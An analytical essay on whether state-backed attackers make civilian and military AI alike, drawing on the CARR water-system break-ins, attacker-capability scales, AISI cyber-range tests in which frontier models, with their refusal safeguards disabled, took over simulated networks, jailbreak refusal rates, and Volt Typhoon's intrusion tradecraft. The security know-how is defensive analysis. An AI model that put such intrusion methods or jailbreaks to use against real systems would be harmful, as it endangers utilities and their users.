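# Whether state-backed attackers erase the difference between civilian and military adversaries

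## The claim that state attackers make civilian and military AI alike

Adversarial pressure is how hard, how often and by what means an opponent works to make a system fail. Many writers on military artificial intelligence hold the sector view, that military AI faces a different kind of opponent from civilian AI because it is military and an enemy state works against it. On the resource view, pressure depends on the attacker's money, skill and time, so a power company targeted by a hostile government is in much the same position as an army. The dispute matters because engineers now put a good deal of civilian AI into military equipment, and the sector view implies that a clean record in civilian service is poor evidence of how that AI will hold up in war. If the resource view is right, a clean record against weak attackers is poor evidence in any sector, and some civilian operators already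 need the same defences as a government ministry.

American water utilities and Ukrainian drone units both have the Russian government as an adversary. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Ukrainian national, Victoria Dubranova, over her alleged work for the group CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Prosecutors allege that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, "founded, funded, and directed" CARR. They also allege that the group broke into public drinking water systems in several states, damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of water. Dubranova pleaded not guilty.

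The drone units face Rubicon, a centre that Russia's defence minister set up in August 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), it grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Rubicon has research groups for AI, computer vision, electronic warfare and reverse engineering, and its combat detachments typically attack Ukrainian drone teams and supply lines well behind the front. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) described its mission as tracking, hunting and killing drone operators. A waterworks in Texas and a drone crew in Donetsk both face attackers linked to the Russian armed forces, but their situations plainly differ. Sector is only one of several things that could explain the difference.

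A state-backed attacker is a government unit, or a group that a government directs, pays or shelters, acting against a computer system or its users. Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, of who carried out an attack. For CARR, that confidence varies by source. The FBI, CISA and NSA, in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), judged only that a GRU unit was "likely" behind the support for CARR's creation. Prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR, but the agencies describe it as a separate group with no GRU involvement, which CARR's administrators helped to found in September 2024 because they were unhappy with the GRU's funding. On the agencies' account, whether a break-in was the work of a state can depend on when it happened.

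Information technology (IT) is office computers and data. The US standards institute NIST defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems that interact with the physical world. In a waterworks, OT includes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has a fix. CARR and its allies did not need one. They scanned the internet for operators' screens that a common remote-desktop tool left open, guessed the password (often the factory default), changed settings and recorded the screen as they did so.

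### The sector view

Kott (2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, gave an early and full statement of the sector view in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*. The paper describes a battlefield crowded with networked sensors, robots and munitions, and calls it "strategically and not randomly dangerous", a phrase Kott and Stump repeat in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019). An enemy studies a vision system and adapts to it, unlike rubble or bad light, which can also defeat it. Kott expected the enemy to destroy machines with gunfire or directed energy, jam their communications, feed them misleading information and, perhaps most dangerously, plant malware on them.

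Because of jamming, the AI cannot count on a distant data centre and has to run on small, low-power processors. Jamming also prevents analysts at a central site from spotting malware and fixing it remotely, as they usually do, so Kott wanted software agents on each device to hunt malware on their own. Learning is harder too, because the enemy keeps changing tactics and may have planted some of the examples the AI learns from. Kott wrote that commercial work on teams of machines had mostly stayed with single platforms in benign settings. Commercial question-answering systems did well on encyclopedias but would not work on data that an enemy had distorted.

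Both papers are forecasts, and neither measures how hard anyone attacks military AI. The comparison with civilian AI is also weak because it rests on a few commercial products that had no determined opponent. A spam filter or a bank's fraud detector would have been a harder test.

Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, examined what was keeping UK defence from benefiting from AI, mostly problems with data, skills and procurement. They listed six military challenges for which they judged AI still immature. Only one concerned the enemy, who may try to deceive an AI system and may use AI to do so. They called this an open research question. For quicker returns, they pointed the defence ministry towards easier tasks that it shares with any large business, and gave logistics and utilities maintenance as examples of where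 businesses already used AI.

The most cautious version is from Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that grew out of the US National Security Commission on AI. They distinguished unintentional failures, such as a change in the data a model receives, from intentional ones, such as an attacker poisoning the training data or tampering with the supply chain. They wrote that national security uses of AI are likely targets of "sustained adversarial efforts". This does not imply that civilian AI escapes such efforts, and they thought their recommendations were relevant to AI in general. Someone who held the resource view could agree with all of this.

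Evidence from the field is scarce. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is building a team to test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles by attacking them. In its description of the programme, *SABER*, DARPA acknowledges that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". In a presentation on the programme, DARPA (2025) stated that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

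### The resource view as an argument

Security engineers often reason from the attacker without considering the target's line of work. *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous column by a Microsoft researcher, reduces threat modelling to whether the adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In the column, a good password and some care with email will probably protect against anyone else, but nothing will protect against Mossad. Its joke table keeps the target fixed as somebody's email account and changes only the attacker, from a former partner to organised criminals to Mossad. More serious schemes, such as RAND's five-step scale, grade attackers instead of dividing them into two groups.

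Applied to AI, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. States attack civilian systems.
2. Civilian AI is among the targets, or inherits the exposure of the systems around it.
3. Pressure follows the attacker's resources, whatever the target's sector.
4. So sector is not the real divide.

Step 1 is not seriously in doubt, given the water cases and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that investigators found inside American power, water and telecom networks.

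A state's resources can be very different from the resources it commits to a particular attack, which complicates step 3. CARR is an exception to Mickens's rule, because its alleged sponsor counts as a Mossad-level adversary, yet a strong password would have stopped many of the break-ins. The FBI, CISA and NSA rated CARR and its allies well below the skilled and patient intruders known as advanced persistent threats, and wrote that the groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt. The resource view therefore has to be about what the attacker commits to the attack, which makes step 3 more plausible and step 4 harder to reach. If a state habitually sends its best people against armies and leaves waterworks to volunteers, sector will still be a good guide to pressure, even though only resources determine that pressure.

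The larger gap is between steps 1 and 2, because a break-in at a utility is not in itself an attack on an AI system. The intruders at the water utilities reached the screen that operators use to watch and adjust the plant. They altered setpoints, cleared alarms and changed passwords to lock the operators out. Usually, staff temporarily lost their view of the process and had to manage it by hand. The agencies do not mention a model, training data or an attempt to fool a classifier.

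An intruder could go on to attack the utility's AI. Suppose the utility runs software that learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm at odd ones. An intruder who falsifies the readings is feeding the software false inputs, whether or not they know it exists. One who stays for months could shape the data it next learns from, and one who reaches the server could copy or replace the model. These attacks are possible only if the utility uses AI, and the slower ones also require patience and some interest in the model. But the agencies describe groups that picked whichever victims were available and wanted attention.

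Counting break-ins also will not settle whether state attackers make civilian and military AI alike. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates even between two kinds of attack on AI when the attackers' capabilities or aims differ. The number of intrusions at utilities is even less direct evidence.

Killing a drone's pilot or jamming its radio link defeats the drone without touching any model aboard. If break-ins at water systems are weak evidence about civilian AI, then strikes on pilots are also weak evidence about military AI, a problem that writers on the military side rarely mention. Both kinds of attack are still connected to AI, because a drone that loses its pilot has to rely on whatever autonomy it carries, much as an alarm system has to rely on whatever readings reach it.

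In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) come close to holding both views. They argue that civilian developers never planned for the contested and jammed conditions of war. They also argue that an energy or communications network under sustained cyber and disinformation pressure already has an attack surface (the points where an attacker can get in or interfere) like that of a military command system, and that the same defences work for both without modification. These claims are consistent if the points of entry are alike but the attackers who use them differ. In that case the resemblance supports step 2 but does little to support step 3. Sofia and colleagues also point to a difference that doesn't depend on the attacker. Many civilian machines can safely stop when something goes wrong, whereas a military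 system that stops may have failed its mission, so the same pressure could still cause different amounts of harm.

### Four parts of adversarial pressure

Both views tend to treat pressure from attackers as a single quantity. *Physical AI* separates attackers by their access, knowledge of the model, persistence, physical proximity and objectives. Splitting pressure into means, intent, permitted actions and access is enough to compare sectors.

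An attacker's means are its tools, skills, people and money. DARPA sorts the means of attacking battlefield AI into physical attack, adversarial AI (data or inputs that mislead a model), cyber attack and electronic warfare. A standard Rubicon detachment has 474 posts, 29 of them in a counter-drone group with radar, jamming and radio-reconnaissance teams. RFE/RL reported that its units specialise by the type of drone they hunt. CARR used free scanning software, guessed passwords and, with GRU money, rented services that flood a website with traffic until it fails.

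Attackers differ in what they intend. Rubicon wants to put particular crews and supply routes out of action. The groups that attacked water systems mostly wanted notoriety, in the agencies' judgement, and exaggerated their results to get it. Attackers can also intend harm that they lack the skill to control. These groups meant to cause physical damage, and sometimes did, without understanding the machinery well enough to predict what would happen.

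An attacker's permitted actions are those its own side allows, whether the limits come from law, orders or fear of retaliation. Rubicon is allowed to kill the people who run the system. According to the agencies, the GRU backed a group whose recruiters wanted an untraceable platform, and a sponsor that hides its involvement presumably wants to avoid the response an open attack would bring. The sector view looks strongest on permitted actions. But the contrast may come from war rather than sector, since a power station in a war zone is civilian and its attackers still work under wartime permissions.

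Access is how close the attacker can get, through a network, through knowledge of the model or by hand, and a civilian system can be more exposed to it than a military one. Armies are vulnerable to physical access because they lose equipment to the enemy. ABC 17 News quoted Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, as saying that the Russians had captured all the main types of Ukrainian drone and studied their electronics, communications and navigation. But a control screen on the open internet is also easy to reach, as is a commercial AI service that answers anyone who signs up. Horvitz and colleagues link failures in machine learning to the ability to probe a model with repeated queries, which a public product gives to every customer.

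This split divides Kott's list of threats into two groups. Destroying or jamming machines depends heavily on permission and physical proximity. Deception and malware depend mainly on means and access, and they work as well against a business as against a brigade.

### Findings that would count

The most direct test would compare how one state service attacks civilian AI and military AI. Using similar tools, people and persistence against both, and stopping at similar limits, would support the resource view, while holding back against civilian AI despite having the access and budget would support the sector view. Comparing civilian companies with each other would also help, because the resource view predicts that a company targeted by a strong intelligence service will have more in common with an army than with a company whose strongest attacker is a criminal gang.

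Step 2 needs evidence of attacks on AI itself that are credibly attributed to a state: the theft of a model, poisoned training data, or inputs built to get past a classifier. More break-ins at waterworks would not strengthen it. The sector view needs cases in which an enemy attacked the model in a fielded military system, not just the vehicle or the crew.

Other results would not fully fit either view. If wartime attacks on civilian utilities resembled attacks on armies, and peacetime attacks on defence ministries resembled attacks on companies, the difference would be between war and peace. If a state used the same means in both sectors but observed different limits in each, the resource view would be right about means and the sector view would be right about permitted actions.

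## Rankings of attackers by resources, and tests of what AI changes

Testing the resource view requires a measure of an attacker's strength that doesn't depend on whom it attacks. A Pentagon advisory board, an industrial standards body and the think tank RAND have each drawn up such a scale, with hostile states at the top. Besides money and skill, all three account for how badly an attacker wants a particular target, which the resource view tends to leave out.

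### Three scales for attackers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, sorts attackers into six tiers by skill and funding. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws. Those in Tiers III and IV have enough money and expertise to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. In 2013 the board placed only a few countries at that level, including the United States, China and Russia.

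The report gives a Cold War example of a created flaw. From the late 1970s, 16 IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad transmitted every keystroke to Soviet intelligence. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off.

The Defense Science Board recommended different responses for higher tiers of attacker. Well-run defences can stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, fixing known flaws is not enough, so defenders also have to plan to limit the damage. Nobody can fully keep out Tiers V and VI, and for those the board relied on deterrence. It also warned that the strongest attackers usually try simple exploits before they expose their best ones, so crude tools are weak evidence of a weak attacker. The CARR break-ins fit this pattern, but they would look the same if the GRU had never meant to use anything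 better.

Some of the board's findings count against the sector view. Pentagon red teams, which play the enemy in exercises, worked in small groups for a few days with tools available to anyone, and typically disrupted the exercise so badly that it had to start again without the cyber attack. The board also thought the country could not afford to protect every military system to the highest standard. It suggested setting apart a small part of the force for that protection, for instance 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. Most of the armed forces would then rely on defences meant for weaker attackers while facing top-tier enemies, much as a power company does.

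IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, a form of OT. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, from an engineering reference site, lists five levels of protection. SL 0 has no requirements, and SL 1 guards against accidental or casual misuse. SL 2 is for deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 is for attacks by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, adds a typical attacker for each level. It puts ordinary hackers at SL 2, hacktivists and terrorists at SL 3, and a highly motivated nation state with multidisciplinary teams at SL 4.

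A standard for ordinary factories and utilities therefore already covers attacks by states, which suggests that at least some civilian engineers plan as the resource view recommends. The typical attackers in Schneider Electric's table are a rough guide at best. CARR's state backing would put it at SL 4 and its presentation as a hacktivist group would put it at SL 3, but its methods belonged at SL 2. An operator who chose defences based on the sponsor's identity would have bought far more protection than these attacks required.

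Under the standard, different parts of one company can have different levels. The IEC, the international body that publishes it, describes a procedure in which the operator divides a site into zones, assesses the risk to each, and sets a target level for each. A power company could reasonably want SL 4 for the zone that holds its breaker controls and SL 2 for one that holds maintenance records, so knowing that the company is civilian would not settle either choice.

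RAND's scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which examines how AI developers could stop attackers from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The scale ranks operations rather than attackers, using five operational capacity levels from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateur attempts. An OC5 operation can have the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art in fields that include cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. They also have legal cover, intercepted communications, and access that their state has built up over decades.

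OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state services, and OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable services give top priority. The same service can run both, so to predict which level it will face, a target needs to know how high a priority it is for a government as well as how wealthy that government is. The target's sector is an imperfect guide to its priority, since a leading AI company could plausibly rank far above a provincial army depot.

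### When an attack is worth making

A simple inequality captures part of what priority does. Suppose that an attacker goes ahead when

p × V > C + R

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of trying, and R is the retaliation the attacker expects. V, C and R share one arbitrary unit. The figures in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the terms interact.

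| Target and time | p | V | C | R | p × V | C + R | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, peace | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | No |
| Utility, war | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Military drone, peace | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | No |
| Military drone, war | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | Yes |

One attacker, with the same people and budget throughout, decides whether to attack the utility and the drone in peacetime and in war. The utility is an easy target of modest value, and the drone is a high-value target that is hard and expensive to attack. In peacetime the attacker leaves both alone because it fears retaliation. Once a war has started, one more attack brings little extra retaliation, so both become worth attacking.

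The target matters when expected retaliation is moderate. The attacker will accept retaliation up to the target's expected value minus the cost of the attack, which is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 for the utility and 6 − 3 = 3 for the drone. Below 1.7 it attacks both, and above 3 it attacks neither. Between the two, perhaps during a tense standoff, it attacks only the drone, and an observer would conclude that the sector view was correct. The attacker's resources are the same in all three cases. Evidence from a single moment could therefore support either view, depending on how much retaliation the attacker expected at the time.

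A state can also reduce R by hiding its involvement. Suppose the victim's government would inflict a loss of 5 in retaliation but has only a one-in-five chance of identifying the sponsor. Expected retaliation falls to 1, and the peacetime attack on the utility goes ahead, with 1.8 against 1.1. Even if the state relies on clumsy volunteers who succeed only 60% of the time, the attack is still just worth making, at 1.2 against 1.1. This is one possible reason for the GRU to back a group like CARR.

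The model leaves out several factors. It treats each attack separately, although a team that is busy with drones has no time for power stations. It holds V fixed, although a power station is probably worth more to an enemy during a war. It also doesn't account for attackers who want notoriety and so gain from being identified, at least by the public. Breaking in quietly and waiting should also provoke less retaliation than sabotage, so a state might break in during peacetime but hold off on sabotage.

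Deterrence works only through R. The Defense Science Board expected deterrence to hold for the foreseeable future only because the attackers in the top tiers were a few states with much to lose, and because the United States could probably identify whoever was behind an attack big enough to threaten the country's existence. It did not expect to deter terrorist groups or lone attackers. Their low skill made them manageable, and AI may be changing that.

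### Controlled tests of AI attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small company network with weak defences. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to gentic.news. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026) reported that a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a simulated industrial control system, which resembles a waterworks more closely than an office network does. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

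AISI then built harder ranges. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest one without human help. That range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI deliberately left none in this one. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it.

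*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range to last much longer.

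*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions, several of which helped the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

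Other conditions make the result hard to apply elsewhere, though they do not clearly favour either side. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, although most organisations now do. Real networks contain old equipment and careless people, which could well make them easier to enter. AISI thought that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

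The lack of defenders seems the most important of these conditions. A 15-hour run gives an alert security team a long time to notice it. A state service would count on avoiding detection for much longer, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models could do so against people looking for them. The sample is also small. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. Even so, the improvement since April is large, and the conditions seem unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

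AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy bears more directly on the second ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model together with OpenAI, reports results from real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), far more than the 34 (15%) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but it still failed most of them.

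Attackers may not need the best model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper and more efficient models. If the researchers are right, restricting access to the strongest model would hold small attackers back only briefly.

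### From a capable model to a capable attacker

AISI measured what the models could do alone. According to Zorz, it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so the test does not show how far a novice would get. Autonomous models are in one respect more worrying than assistants, because a person who only has to state a goal needs hardly any skill. But a novice would still have to get hold of a model without safeguards, find a way to run it against a real target, and understand the target well enough to choose a goal that does damage. CARR had trouble understanding its targets that well even after it had got into their systems.

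Safeguards make misuse harder but don't fully prevent it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may find a request that Astra doesn't refuse, unless OpenAI's monitoring catches the attempts first. Safeguards on one company's product also don't apply to models that anyone can download.

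Evidence from real attacks is more modest than the test results. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (September 2026) that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In the same article, Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued that attacks would probably grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

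Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that by late November the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The agency attributed much of the rise to free hacking software combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security.

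These observations mostly concern the bottom of the scales. An attacker who exploits familiar weaknesses more cheaply may attack more often but is still in Tier I or II. The AISI and Irregular tests are relevant to higher tiers, because the models in them had to do original security research. In 2013 the Defense Science Board used the ability to discover new flaws to separate Tier III from Tier II, and discovering them then took funding and specialists. A model that can do some of this for a few hundred dollars would put part of Tier III within reach of people who could never have hired the specialists. The gap between what models can do in tests and what attackers are doing with them may last only months, or it may persist because most attackers do well enough without anything new. The evidence so far is compatible with both.

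The inequality suggests that AI would make the most difference to attackers who lacked skill and had little to fear. Suppose a friendly government protects a small criminal group, so that R is only 0.3. Without AI, the group has a 10% chance of success against the utility and a cost of 0.5. It stays away, because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 is less than 0.8. If AI raises its chance to 60% and cuts the cost to 0.1, it attacks, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than 0.4. The state that was considering the utility in peacetime would still hold back with the same AI. Its cost was already only 0.1, and even certain success at no cost would give it 2 against a retaliation of 5. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values.

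The NCSC similarly judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In an earlier assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the agency expected the spread of AI tools to enable more states and non-state groups to break into networks. It also judged that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more to attack. That is relevant to the weak step in the argument for the resource view, from attacks on civilian systems to attacks on civilian AI, although greater exposure does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

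If AI does narrow the gap, it partly weakens the claim that state-backed attackers are what makes civilian and military AI alike. A utility that no state is interested in could still face an attacker with something like a state's skill. The resource view would still be correct that skill matters more than sector, but an attacker's budget would predict its skill less well than it does now.

### What a state keeps when skill is cheap

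States can use AI too, and they can spend more on it. AISI thought bigger budgets, better software and expert guidance would improve its models' results, and a large intelligence service has all three. How much the extra money helps depends on the target. It could buy very little on Zero Energy, because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded every time at a median cost of $168. Money and experts might still be decisive on the challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed in Irregular's tests. If so, the gap between states and other attackers would close first at poorly defended targets, and most utilities and small businesses are probably less well defended than a nuclear command system.

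An AI program can try the same entry points for weeks, and the NCSC has already seen attackers become more persistent. But a model that finishes its work in 15 hours does not give its user a reason to wait for years. A criminal gang needs an income, and an activist group may fall apart or lose interest, while a state can pay people to keep access to a network that it may never use. The typewriter operation produced intelligence for years with no deadline and no need to make a profit.

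Human agents are even harder to replace. The Defense Science Board expected a full-scale conflict to include traitorous insiders and corrupted supply chains, both of which depend on people who can handle the equipment or vouch for it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the OC scale to the know-how behind AI systems and finds 44 ways of stealing it, in nine categories. Some of that know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A small attacker with an excellent hacking model would still need a person in the room. A state can recruit an employee, or threaten one whose family lives within its borders, and protect its officers if the operation fails.

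Legal shelter lowers the expected penalty for every attack. An independent hacker may be arrested at home or while travelling, and AI doesn't change that, except perhaps by making it harder to establish who was responsible. A government officer working in their own country has little to fear from a foreign court. States can extend this protection to groups they don't formally employ, which is one reason it is so hard to distinguish state-backed attackers from tolerated criminals. Such a group can benefit from both AI and shelter, since AI provides the skill and the government keeps R low. The combination may matter more to civilian operators than either AI or shelter alone.

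AI does least to make physical force available to more attackers. Nevo and colleagues included physical operations among the skills available at the top of their scale, and the Defense Science Board expected cyber attacks in a major war to accompany conventional ones. A small group that gained a state's hacking skill would still have no artillery to fire at a drone's pilot or long-range missiles to fire at a power station when its operators restored the controls. Utilities and armies usually escape such attacks in peacetime, but both can be within range in a war.

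## Investigations of China's hidden access to power, water and telecom networks

A state that fears retaliation has a reason to break into a foreign power company and leave its equipment alone. This is called pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. American investigators believe that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has been doing this for years. The case is more useful than the CARR break-ins for comparing civilian and military targets, because Volt Typhoon has also targeted defence contractors.

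Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, published their first reports on the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European database of cyber incidents, traces the group's break-ins on Guam and the US mainland back to mid-2021. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

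The main public account of the group's methods is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, wrote with the NSA and the FBI after helping victims respond. The agencies had confirmed break-ins at several organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks they found signs that the group had kept access for at least five years, which would mean the campaign began around early 2019 or before.

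### How Volt Typhoon gets in and stays in

Before breaking into a network, Volt Typhoon studies its layout, its security, who administers it and how the target's employees normally behave. This research seems to help the intruders avoid detection later. In some cases they may have used stolen accounts only during working hours, when a login was less likely to set off an alert.

The attackers usually enter through an edge device, such as a router or firewall, that connects the organisation to the internet. They exploit both zero-days and publicly known flaws. Once inside, they try to get an administrator's password, often by exploiting another flaw, though some victims had stored one insecurely on the edge device.

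An administrator's account lets the group reach the domain controller, the server that checks passwords across a Windows network. The group copies the database of user accounts, which holds the passwords in scrambled form, and probably unscrambles them on its own computers, where the victim can't see the attempts. The group can then log in as almost any user on the network.

At each stage the group prefers to "live off the land," using tools already installed on the victim's system, so software that searches for malicious files has little to find. The victim has to tell an intruder from a real administrator when both use the same tools and a valid password. The group also deletes selected logs.

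Volt Typhoon often uses these accounts to look for ways to reach OT. The agencies saw it try manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment connected to the office network. In some cases it already had working passwords from the stolen database. The agencies warned that an intruder with this access could tamper with the cooling in server rooms or disrupt energy and water controls. At some sites the group could also have reached the security cameras. In one confirmed case it had entered a control system and was in a position to enter a second.

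CISA and its partners report that once the group had working accounts, it did little except explore the network further.

### Why investigators suspect planned sabotage

The agencies judged with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning in office networks so that it could reach and disrupt operational technology. They inferred this from the group's targets and behaviour, which did not seem to fit ordinary espionage. A water company holds few secrets that would justify years of effort by a foreign intelligence service. Volt Typhoon was looking for passwords, a map of the network and a route to the pumps, all of which an attacker would want before cutting off the water.

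The strongest evidence is probably that the group kept renewing its old access. The agencies agreed with private researchers that it stole passwords and explored the networks but didn't take other data out. Yet it kept returning to the same organisations, often over several years. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it copied the database twice in nine months. Stolen passwords stop working when people change them, so an attacker who keeps collecting new ones and does nothing else with them is presumably saving the access for later.

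This reasoning has weak points. Because the group deletes logs, investigators could have missed data theft. A government might also want the option of sabotage without having decided to use it, and the evidence inside a victim's network would look the same in either case. One confirmed move into a control system is thin evidence for a campaign across several sectors, even counting the other victims for which the group held working OT passwords. CyberScoop (2025) reported in August that some US officials were still trying to work out what Volt Typhoon's end goal had been.

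### A small utility in Massachusetts

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility, serve two towns in Massachusetts. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* attributes a break-in there to Volt Typhoon. According to *Dark Reading*, a trade-press article summarised by the research organisation MITRE, the intruders got in through a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, and they went unnoticed for more than 300 days.

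The industrial security company Dragos was already installing its monitoring product at Littleton when the intrusion came to light, and it sped up the installation. It tracks the intruders as Voltzite, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Its analysts saw them moving between computers close to the utility's OT and concluded that they were there to collect data on OT systems. The intruders took no sensitive customer data. The utility then changed its network layout to make whatever they had learned about it less useful.

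The theft of OT data slightly complicates the agencies' claim that the group takes only passwords. But it fits the theory of planned sabotage well, because a foreign government has few other uses for a layout of the control equipment.

MITRE says the separation between Littleton's office (IT) and operational (OT) networks kept the intruders out of the OT network. Dragos says IT and OT traffic mixed on one network, and lists this among the problems the utility had before it installed Dragos's product. Both could be true if the separation was only partial. Dragos also has a commercial reason to stress how exposed the utility was, since it sells the remedy.

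It is unclear why a Chinese state group would spend most of a year in the network of such a small utility. CISA and its partners noted that some victims are small organisations with weak security that provide critical services to larger organisations or important places. Littleton may have been one of these, or it may just have had a firewall that was easy to get through. The group did not need a zero-day to break in, and even the strongest attackers may rarely need one against small utilities.

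### The Silent Train relay chains

Volt Typhoon hides its location by passing its traffic through other people's devices. It used the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers. Most were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers had stopped issuing security fixes, according to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the botnet in early 2024. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports that the group quickly set up new servers, and that by that September researchers at SecurityScorecard had seen it moving traffic through hijacked routers in New Caledonia.

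In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecom company Lumen, described a larger operation that it calls Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that Volt Typhoon had been using it since late 2023, so it was already running when the authorities disrupted the KV botnet. The group relied on it more heavily afterwards.

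Silent Train consists of short-lived chains of hijacked devices, including home-office routers and internet-connected gadgets. Zetter (2026) explains in *Silent Train* that the group uses each chain once, to enter one target, and then discards it. If the group returns to the same target, it builds a new chain. Defenders often share lists of internet addresses that attackers have used so that they can block them, but these lists are little help against addresses that the attacker will never use again.

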